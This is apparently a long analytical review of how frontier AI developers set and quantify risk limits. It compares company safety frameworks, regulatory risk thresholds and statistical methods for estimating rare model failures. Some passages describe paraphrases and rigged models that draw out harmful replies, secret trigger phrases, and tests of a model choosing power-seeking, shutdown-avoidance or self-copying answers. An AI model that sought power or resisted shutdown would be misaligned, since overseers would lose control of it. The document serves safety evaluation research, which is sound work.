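Yearly risk after 20 releases = 0.1% × 1.2^20 ≈ 3.8%

The risk is now 38 times as high, though no release broke the rule. The last release added about 0.6 percentage points, six times the original risk. If the developers had instead limited each model's added risk to a fifth of the original 0.1%, the total would have reached only 0.5%.

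The risks from real models don't compound this neatly, and better defences could lower the risk between releases. But whatever the exact figures, a marginal limit restricts only the risk each release adds, so the total can still grow. For this reason, Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let standards weaken across the whole industry. Meta's framework has a related weakness, because its critical threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a disaster, and a second model with the same ability might not meet it.

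### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process, with each of these four areas counting equally. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They gave less credit when a company said it "may" do something than when it said it "will".

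Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The table shows the scores for the five developers compared above.

| Developer | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risk | Defining a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 16% |
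| Meta | 21% | 27% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 13% |

Anthropic had the highest score overall but one of the lowest for defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored highest on tolerance because it describes specific outcomes to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. But Meta got only 10% for combining probability with severity, given for expressing hope that researchers would learn to quantify risks.

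Companies scored just as low for setting numerical requirements for their safeguards, with none above 10% for safeguards against misuse. Engineers call a measurable sign of danger a key risk indicator and a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works a key control indicator. A good framework pairs the two. For example, if a model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking ability, the jailbreak success rate must be below 1%.

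The assessment covers what companies have written down, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it has dealt with a third of its risk. A careful developer would score badly if its document were short, and detailed promises could earn a high score even for a company that breaks them. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the report in which developers usually publish them. A company could also earn points for thresholds set far too high to catch anything.

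The ranking depends partly on what the assessors chose to measure. AI Lab Watch, which also considers matters outside the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. It also took the criteria from earlier work whose lead author, Siméon Campos, worked on the assessment too. Stelling and colleagues disclose the link with G42 and publish their reasons for every score. The finding on probabilities is more reliable than the ranking, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

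### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

Collman and colleagues go further than SaferAI. Their critique is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. They argue that a developer should estimate the chance that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests fail to detect one, and the risk that remains after it applies every safeguard. In the five frameworks they reviewed, they found no process for making these estimates and no stated level of acceptable remaining risk.

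Collman and colleagues compare managing AI risk to crossing a minefield. They say the frameworks help developers avoid the mines they can detect, but make almost no allowance for the ones they can't. For example, Anthropic's policy left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company didn't understand the danger well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that it is small.

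They also object to treating a clean test as proof that a model lacks an ability. Suppose 10% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and the tests detect it in 80% of those models and never raise a false alarm:

Chance that a model which passes is dangerous = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

A developer that treats a pass as proof of safety acts as if the warning system could not have missed the danger. A 2.2% chance of a miss would matter a great deal for a disaster that could kill millions.

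Several developers have explained their caution about numbers, usually by citing the state of the science. In its framework, Microsoft defends thresholds stated in words rather than numbers as more flexible while understanding of frontier risks is "nascent", according to METR. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that it is still working towards. Ziosi and colleagues also find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks, which partly supports the developers' defence. But they add that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management, or may even undermine it.

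Some of the MIRI critique is out of date. It assessed OpenAI's 2023 framework and a draft of xAI's. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, if a model may be hiding its abilities, staff should either find a way to draw them out or assume a cautious upper limit. Google DeepMind's framework now covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI also tightened controls on Astra when it merely couldn't rule out the Critical level, which is the kind of allowance for error that Collman and colleagues had found missing.

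Collman and colleagues' central complaint has held up better. Stelling and colleagues examined later documents with a different method and still found no stated probability. The word "confidence" in the critique's title is more debatable, since a company can leave out a number because it doesn't know it. Still, a company that releases a model anyway is acting as if the dangers it left out are small. Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding, but a reader can reject that and still accept their criticism of the documents.

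The developers' reply confuses an estimate of the risk with a limit on it. The evidence for an estimate is poor, but a company can choose how much risk to accept before it can measure anything. It could announce, for example, that it won't run more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing a thousand people. If its honest estimate then ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the public would learn that the company couldn't claim to meet its limit, even though the estimate was very rough.

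Companies can also use immature science as an excuse to ignore a danger. Cohere left autonomous and self-replicating AI out of its framework, saying that research on their likelihood had "limited" methodological maturity. A company could instead respond to the same weak evidence by taking more care.

A published limit would have drawbacks. A company might pick a figure it could never test and use it to look rigorous. It would also take a legal risk, because California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, although it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation. A vague promise is much harder to break than a numerical one, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less. Collman and colleagues suspect companies have a stronger motive, the fear that an honest total would alarm investors and politicians. They don't prove this, and the lack of figures is consistent both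 with their explanation and with companies simply not knowing the total.

### What the EU requires

According to the extract in METR's comparison, signatories of the EU Code must define measurable "risk tiers" for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, to judge whether the risk is acceptable. They can choose to add estimates of the risk itself. Neither this rule nor the matching one in California's SB 53 sets a maximum probability of harm, so a developer can satisfy both with the kind of implicit limit it already uses.

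One requirement in the Code could force developers to think ahead. At least one tier for each risk must be a level that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no hacking level above Critical, which Astra has already reached. To comply, OpenAI would need a higher tier, either in its rewritten framework or in the separate one it wrote for its legal duties. It would then have to describe hacking ability beyond that of a model it has already released.

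## How can a tolerable level of risk be put into numbers?

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants have set numerical limits on catastrophic risk for decades, and several researchers want similar limits for AI. Working out whether a particular AI model stays below a limit is much harder than choosing one, because many of the inputs to the risk estimate have to come from experts' guesses about attacks that nobody has seen.

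### How other industries set limits

In US aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. That is one failure in 114,155 years of non-stop flying by a single plane, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). Nobody could test a plane for that long, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail, then calculate how often a fatal combination of failures should occur.

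Nuclear regulators commonly set a limit on core damage frequency of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Core damage means the fuel overheats badly enough to break down, though the containment building may still keep the radioactive material from reaching the public. If 400 reactors ran at this limit, one would suffer core damage about every 25 years on average. A limit per reactor doesn't cap the industry's total risk, which grows with the number of reactors, and a limit per AI model would have the same problem.

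AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour or a reactor-year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that a twelve-month period might suit the business cycle. But a group could spend several years building a biological weapon with a model's help, and the attack would fall outside that period. A geographic boundary is also hard to set. The US nuclear regulator counts the people within 50 miles of a plant when it considers accidents that kill many, but a model can contribute to harm anywhere in the world.

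British operators must also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Koessler and colleagues trace this rule to a 1974 law on health and safety at work. Regulators usually combine it with two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, the upper limit is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000, and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

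Suppose a new valve would prevent an average of 0.05 deaths a year, and society values preventing one death at £2 million. The valve is then worth £100,000 a year. If it cost £150,000 a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but ALARP would normally require it because the cost is only slightly more than the benefit. If it cost £5 million a year, the operator could refuse to install it.

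Critics say the ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable") is vague and leads to harmful risk aversion. Its main attraction for AI is that developers must keep reducing risk where practicable, even when they are already below the upper limit. For example, OpenAI couldn't drop its new monitoring of training runs merely because a few years had passed without an incident.

### Drawing an F–N curve

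A limit on each person's risk doesn't distinguish between deaths that come one at a time and deaths that come all at once. Suppose each of a million people has a 1-in-a-million chance of dying from some hazard each year. If the chances are independent, about one person dies a year. If they all depend on the same event, nobody dies in most years, but about once in a million years everybody does. Regulators therefore set separate limits on societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) credits Starr, an early writer on acceptable risk, with distinguishing it from individual risk.

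An F–N curve plots societal risk. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes usually go up in multiples of ten. A regulator can set a limit by drawing a straight line on the graph, and an operator exceeds the limit if any part of its curve rises above that line.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This gives only one point on the graph, so anyone who wants a limit for larger disasters has to choose a slope. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare:

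Limit = 1/5,000 × 50/N

With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times as rare:

Limit = 1/5,000 × (50/N)²

The table compares these two lines with a Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues cite. The Dutch limit also has a slope of −2 but starts much lower. The figures for a million deaths extend all three lines far beyond the scale of ordinary industrial accidents.

| Deaths in one event | British point, slope −1 | British point, slope −2 | Dutch nuclear limit |
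|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 1 quadrillion |

With a slope of −1, the limit multiplied by the number of deaths is always 0.01, so the limit allows the same expected loss for a disaster of any size. A steeper slope gives extra weight to large disasters, which can also break a society's institutions. The argument against a steeper slope is that money spent preventing one huge accident might save more lives if it were spent preventing many small ones.

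Another reason to distrust the extension is that the British regulator set its limit for industrial sites, and a million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50. The method can also fail a plant with a lower expected loss than one it passes. Suppose plant A's only danger is an accident that kills exactly 50 people, with a 1-in-4,000 chance each year. It fails the British test with an expected loss of 0.0125 deaths a year. Plant B is exactly at the slope −1 limit for accidents that kill 50, 1,000 and a million people. It passes, though its expected loss is about 0.03 deaths a year, more than twice plant A's.

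Existing limits don't settle what level of risk is tolerable either, because they vary so much. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under one British limit on transporting dangerous substances. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, the unacceptable level is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000 times as strict.

How much the choice of slope matters depends on the actual risk from AI. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction works out at about 1% a year, which is a million times the slope −1 limit for a million deaths. If he is even roughly right, AI exceeds the limit on either slope. If the real chance of a million deaths were 1 in a billion a year, AI would be within the slope −1 limit but would exceed the other limit by a factor of 2,000.

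### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose using a limit of this kind to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Researchers would then build a risk model, which adds probabilities to a threat model, and use it to find the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the threshold.

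Suppose the limit for an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000 a year, that 20 people a year try to use the model for one, and that 1 in 100 of them gets past the safeguards. The greatest tolerable chance that an attacker who gets through will succeed is:

1/100,000 ÷ (20 × 1/100) = 1 in 20,000

The developer must then work out which test score corresponds to a 1-in-20,000 chance of success, which is far too small to measure in a trial with volunteers. Stronger safeguards would make this easier, because if only 1 attacker in 10,000 got past them, the tolerable chance of success would rise to 1 in 200.

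Under this proposal, a company sets its limit before it sees a risk estimate, so it can't choose a limit to fit the estimate. It can also measure the risks from hacking and biological weapons in the same unit, which makes it easier to see where more safety spending would do the most good.

The main objection to a firm limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. To make it harder to understate the risk, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no assessor controls the total.

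For these reasons they want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. This is a sensible use of a rough number, but it leaves a company free to exceed the limit as long as it follows the procedure.

### Recent proposals for AI limits

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers eventually state their risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds, as a practical test, that different evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed the limit.

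Many current thresholds would struggle to pass that test. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model can reach OpenAI's "High" level for hacking without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because OpenAI looks at what the model can do and Google DeepMind at the harm it would add. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no hacking threshold at all. They propose a common minimum that outsiders could audit, based on the expected harm from each kind of attack:

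Expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm AI adds is this figure with AI minus the figure without it. The calculation also accounts for how the developer releases the model. Limiting access to approved users lowers the estimate compared with public access, while releasing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) can raise it, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

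The result depends heavily on the starting point. Anterola and colleagues assume that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion in losses worldwide each year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in losses reported to it in 2024. An AI model that added $1 billion of harm a year would raise the larger total by 0.2% but the smaller one by 6%. Anterola and colleagues describe all their inputs as illustrations that better evidence should replace.

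They found too little evidence to justify any number for biological weapons. This is a serious gap, because many AI leaders worry about these weapons most. For AI that automates AI research, they measure whether a model speeds up progress beyond the existing trend, since automated research could contribute to many different disasters.

### How a risk model works

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed attempt to calculate such risks for AI. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by a powerful state. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker each year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps in the attack, such as breaking in, gaining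 administrator rights and copying data.

They began with a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. In the example they describe most fully, criminal gangs of about ten people hold medium-sized companies' data to ransom. They estimated that 10 such gangs use this method, that each makes 200 attempts a year and that about 10% of attempts succeed:

10 × 200 × 10% = 200 successful attacks a year

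They then needed to know how AI changes each factor. No data link a model's test scores to real attacks, so they invited 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates, and nine took part. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how much an AI that could do each one would help the gangs. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasoning and estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence and that the nuclear industry also relies on expert estimates.

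To show how uncertainty in each factor affects the total, a computer draws a random value for each factor from one expert's range and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times with different experts, producing a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure. Multiplying all the lowest values together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the factors are unlikely to all be low at once. If two independent factors each have a 5% chance of falling below their low estimates, both will do so only 1 time in 400.

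In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher when attackers used the best AI of 2025 than when they had no useful AI. The estimate rose most for amateur phishing. It fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a powerful state and ransom attacks on large companies.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the nine experts assessed only the ransom attacks on medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the real experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The real experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

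The two falls may also be partly an artefact of how the estimates were made. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million, so the average is about $6 million. An estimator who gives a narrow, symmetrical range around $1 million lowers the estimated average by five-sixths, even though the actual risk is unchanged. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical.

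They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. The output is also unsuitable for an F–N curve, because it is the average damage per year. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer the probability that damage exceeds a given amount, which would require a separate model of rare, extreme cases.

### Pairing scenario writers with insurers

A risk model can include only disasters that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to widen the range of disasters considered. One group writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process starts again with new stories.

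The idea comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The programme specified the amount of caesium, the wind and the area affected, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. These details let insurers calculate losses even though no such attack had occurred.

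Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to stay independent of each other. This should help, because someone who has spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely. They also expect the process to calm excessive fears, since an underwriter can give an incoherent story a low probability.

However, the Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal. Insurers were asked to estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was. Estimating the likelihood is the harder part for AI too, and underwriters have no claims history to draw on.

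A detailed scenario is also much less likely than the general type of event it represents. The chance of a caesium bomb on that corner at 11:00 on one particular Tuesday is almost zero, but a radioactive attack on some American city is much more likely. An underwriter has to price all similar events together, and it isn't obvious how many scenarios count as similar.

### Where the calculations can mislead

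A single figure can rest on rough estimates that the reader doesn't see. Murray and colleagues reached their estimate of 10 gangs by starting with 700 criminal affiliates and multiplying by a series of fractions. One fraction was the share of affiliates that both lock a victim's files and steal them, which they put at 40%. They chose that figure because it was the most directly usable, though they also cite reports that thieves take data in 83% to 96% of ransom cases, a category that includes cases where nobody locks the files. Their final range is 1 to 40 gangs. Because they publish all of this, a critic can dispute the 40% in particular, which is a real advantage over a company merely calling a risk "low".

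Missing scenarios can matter more than errors in the ones on the list. Suppose a careful model puts the yearly risk at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it has overlooked a route to disaster with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. The overlooked route adds:

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

That is ten times the calculated risk, so more work on the known scenarios would barely improve the total. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different method from theirs.

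Dependence between steps can also make a risk look much too small. Suppose an attack has four steps and the average attacker has a 10% chance of completing any one of them. Multiplying gives a 1-in-10,000 chance of success. But suppose 1 attacker in 10 is skilled and completes each step 70% of the time, while the rest manage each step only 1 time in 30. The average for a single step is still 10%, but the chance of completing all four is now:

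1/10 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 2.4%

The real risk is 240 times the first answer. The multiplication is correct only if each probability assumes that the attacker has already completed the earlier steps. In this example, someone who has completed the first step is probably skilled, so the chance of completing the second is about 50%. Murray and colleagues told their experts to make this adjustment, but it is hard to do in one's head. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attacks on different victims can also depend on one another, since damage can cascade through connected systems.

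### How to count the benefits

People accept more risk from an activity that does them more good. Koessler and colleagues therefore think a regulator should consider AI's benefits when it sets a limit on risk, and set a looser limit if the benefits are greater. Few regulators have done this systematically, and most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators are an exception. They used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. This method would work badly for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

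Even a correct count of the benefits could be misleading, because the developer should compare releasing now with releasing later. Suppose a new model would save 20,000 lives a year through better medicine, but releasing it now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths, so the benefits of release seem to outweigh the risk within a year. But if a month of extra safety work would remove the danger, waiting would avoid those 10,000 expected deaths and give up only a month of the benefits, or about 1,700 lives.

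### Who may accept the risk?

Unlike airline passengers, who choose to fly, most people who could die in an AI-assisted pandemic will have had no say in the model's release. A developer that sets its own limit accepts a risk on their behalf while collecting much of the profit. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set AI risk limits. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, decides how often catastrophic failures may happen.

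A regulator would need information from companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and from governments, which have intelligence about who might attempt an attack. The regulator would also have to check the companies' estimates, perhaps by making its own, because a company with a finished model will be tempted to estimate the risk as just below the limit.

Governments aren't neutral about risk limits either. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that they have let AI's promoters replace risk tolerances with arms-race reasoning, in which falling behind a rival seems worse than lowering safety standards. A government that thinks this way might set a looser limit than a cautious company would choose for itself.

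One remedy is to consult the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this when it drew up its safety goals in the early 1980s, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers do the same while no regulator sets the limit. Consultation can show how people weigh a small chance of disaster against benefits such as cheaper medicine, but only if they are given an honest estimate of that chance.

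National consultation would still leave out most of the people at risk. An American agency could ask Americans how much danger they will accept from American models, but a pandemic would also kill people in countries that had no part in the decision and may have benefited little from the models. Aviation deals with this partly through the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency whose members agree on common safety standards, but AI has no equivalent.

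## Can the probability of a failure nobody has seen be estimated?

Developers can sometimes forecast how often a model will produce a bad output that never appeared in their tests, often to within a factor of ten. Nobody has shown that developers can do this for a catastrophe, which also depends on who uses the model, what those users do next and what other obstacles they face.

### What a clean test record proves

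Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a record that clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the record still leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, because a model that failed that often would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. The table applies the rule to a model that people use a billion times a day.

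| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If one of 3,000 tests fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

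The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true failure rate could be zero. It also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will get in use. A team that tries 30 prompts a hundred times each has run 3,000 tests, but the results don't show how often the model would fail on other prompts.

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while popular models answer billions a day. Running billions of tests before each release isn't practical, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test than whether the model passed.

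### Forecasting from the worst queries

A model chooses its words partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on the five-hundredth try. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call the chance that a query produces a given bad behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Measuring this probability can distinguish two queries that both pass a single test, even though one has a 1-in-100 chance of failing and the other a 1-in-a-billion chance.

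They then look at how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n reaches. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, predicts that the top of a distribution will take one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel shape, the relationship is:

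−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

To find the constants C and k, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, convert each to a score of −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

The invented figures below show how this works with a test set of 1,000 queries. In this example, each tenfold increase in rarity cuts −ln Q by a third.

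| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

If the team had tried each query in this test set once, none would have been likely to fail. But the worst of 100,000 similar queries is forecast to fail about once in 60 attempts. This forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. If the second figure had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast would have been about 1 in 310.

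Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries can be used to forecast the risk in a much larger one. They used requests for instructions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all of which are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast the risk for the worst query across a wider range of settings, some with only 100 test queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

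The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the forecast and actual probabilities in that 28% were probably negligible, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten.

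The researchers also forecast misaligned choices by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. In the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error was 14 points, only slightly better than the simpler method's 18. Choosing a bad answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from actually escaping a data centre.

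The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six. Jones and colleagues think their line would extend that far, but checking this would require generating billions of queries. The method also assumes that rare queries are more extreme versions of common ones. If a model misbehaves only in response to a secret phrase that appears in one query in ten million, the ten worst of a thousand ordinary queries will show no sign of it.

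### Sampling from a rigged model

Measuring a small elicitation probability takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the chance of one fixed sentence or keyword. Researchers can measure the chance of any harmful reply with importance sampling, in which they sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave often, then correct for the alteration.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request 1 time in 10,000. In 500 attempts, there is a 95% chance of seeing none. Suppose a rigged version does it in 100 of 500 attempts, and each of those replies is 2,000 times as likely from the rigged model as from the original. Each one then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure:

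Estimated rate = (100 × 1/2,000) ÷ 500 = 1 in 10,000

Researchers can make the correction because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, which lets them compare the two models' probabilities for the same reply. But if the rigged version is too different from the original, it will write harmful replies that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes erratic.

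In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made five small open models less likely to refuse requests by adding a pattern of numbers to the models' internal activity. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They also found that testing each request only once understates how many requests can produce a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B was given 313 harmful requests, none of which used a jailbreak. When it answered each once with its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

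Rewording the question changed the risk even more. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, was about 1 in a million. For the worst of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases, it was 19%. A developer that tested only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from that paraphrase by a factor of about 200,000.

The very small estimates are less certain than the larger ones. Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm a rate much below 1 in 10,000, and they left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harm. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most frontier models. Another AI model judges which replies are harmful, and its mistakes affect the estimate.

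### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. An event with a 1-in-a-million chance might be the last of six steps, each with a 1-in-10 chance once the previous one has happened. With 1,000 samples at each step, researchers could estimate all six probabilities from about 6,000 runs. With ordinary sampling, they would need 10 million runs to see the event ten times.

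Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this approach to estimate how often models get stuck writing extremely long replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest replies, all at least 878 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They varied those prompts to make a new group that also passed 878 tokens, kept the longest tenth again, and repeated the process. The cut-off rose to 1,719 tokens and then 8,118. About a third of the final group passed the target of 20,000:

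1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335 ≈ 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have produced about one such reply. The method needs only prompts and replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues applied it to ten open models and two commercial ones. They checked four of their estimates against ordinary sampling, and all four agreed. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

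The prompts were odd strings of tokens that a small second model helped generate. Changing that second model sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as failure rates to expect with real users.

Researchers have tested splitting on much rarer events only in tiny models. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated the chance that a model with one, two or four layers would choose a particular next token after random text. The true chances ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and the team that built the benchmark had measured them with about 4.3 billion samples. A 1-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in that many samples, so its measured chance is uncertain by about half.

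Parulekar and Liu's splitting method had less overall bias than its strongest rival, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. Methods that searched through possible inputs often failed to find the event and so estimated its probability as zero. The top-ranked method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer the rival, because a false alarm would delay the release, while missing a real danger could lead to deaths. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety.

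Splitting also requires a way to tell which of two samples is closer to disaster. This is easy when the failure is defined by reply length, but there may be no such measure for a model that cooperates fully until it sees a chance to escape.

### Replaying real conversations

These three methods start from queries that researchers or other models wrote, which may not resemble what users ask, while OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations that users had allowed the company to use, removed identifying details, and deleted the old model's last reply. The new model wrote its own reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic to test its predictions.

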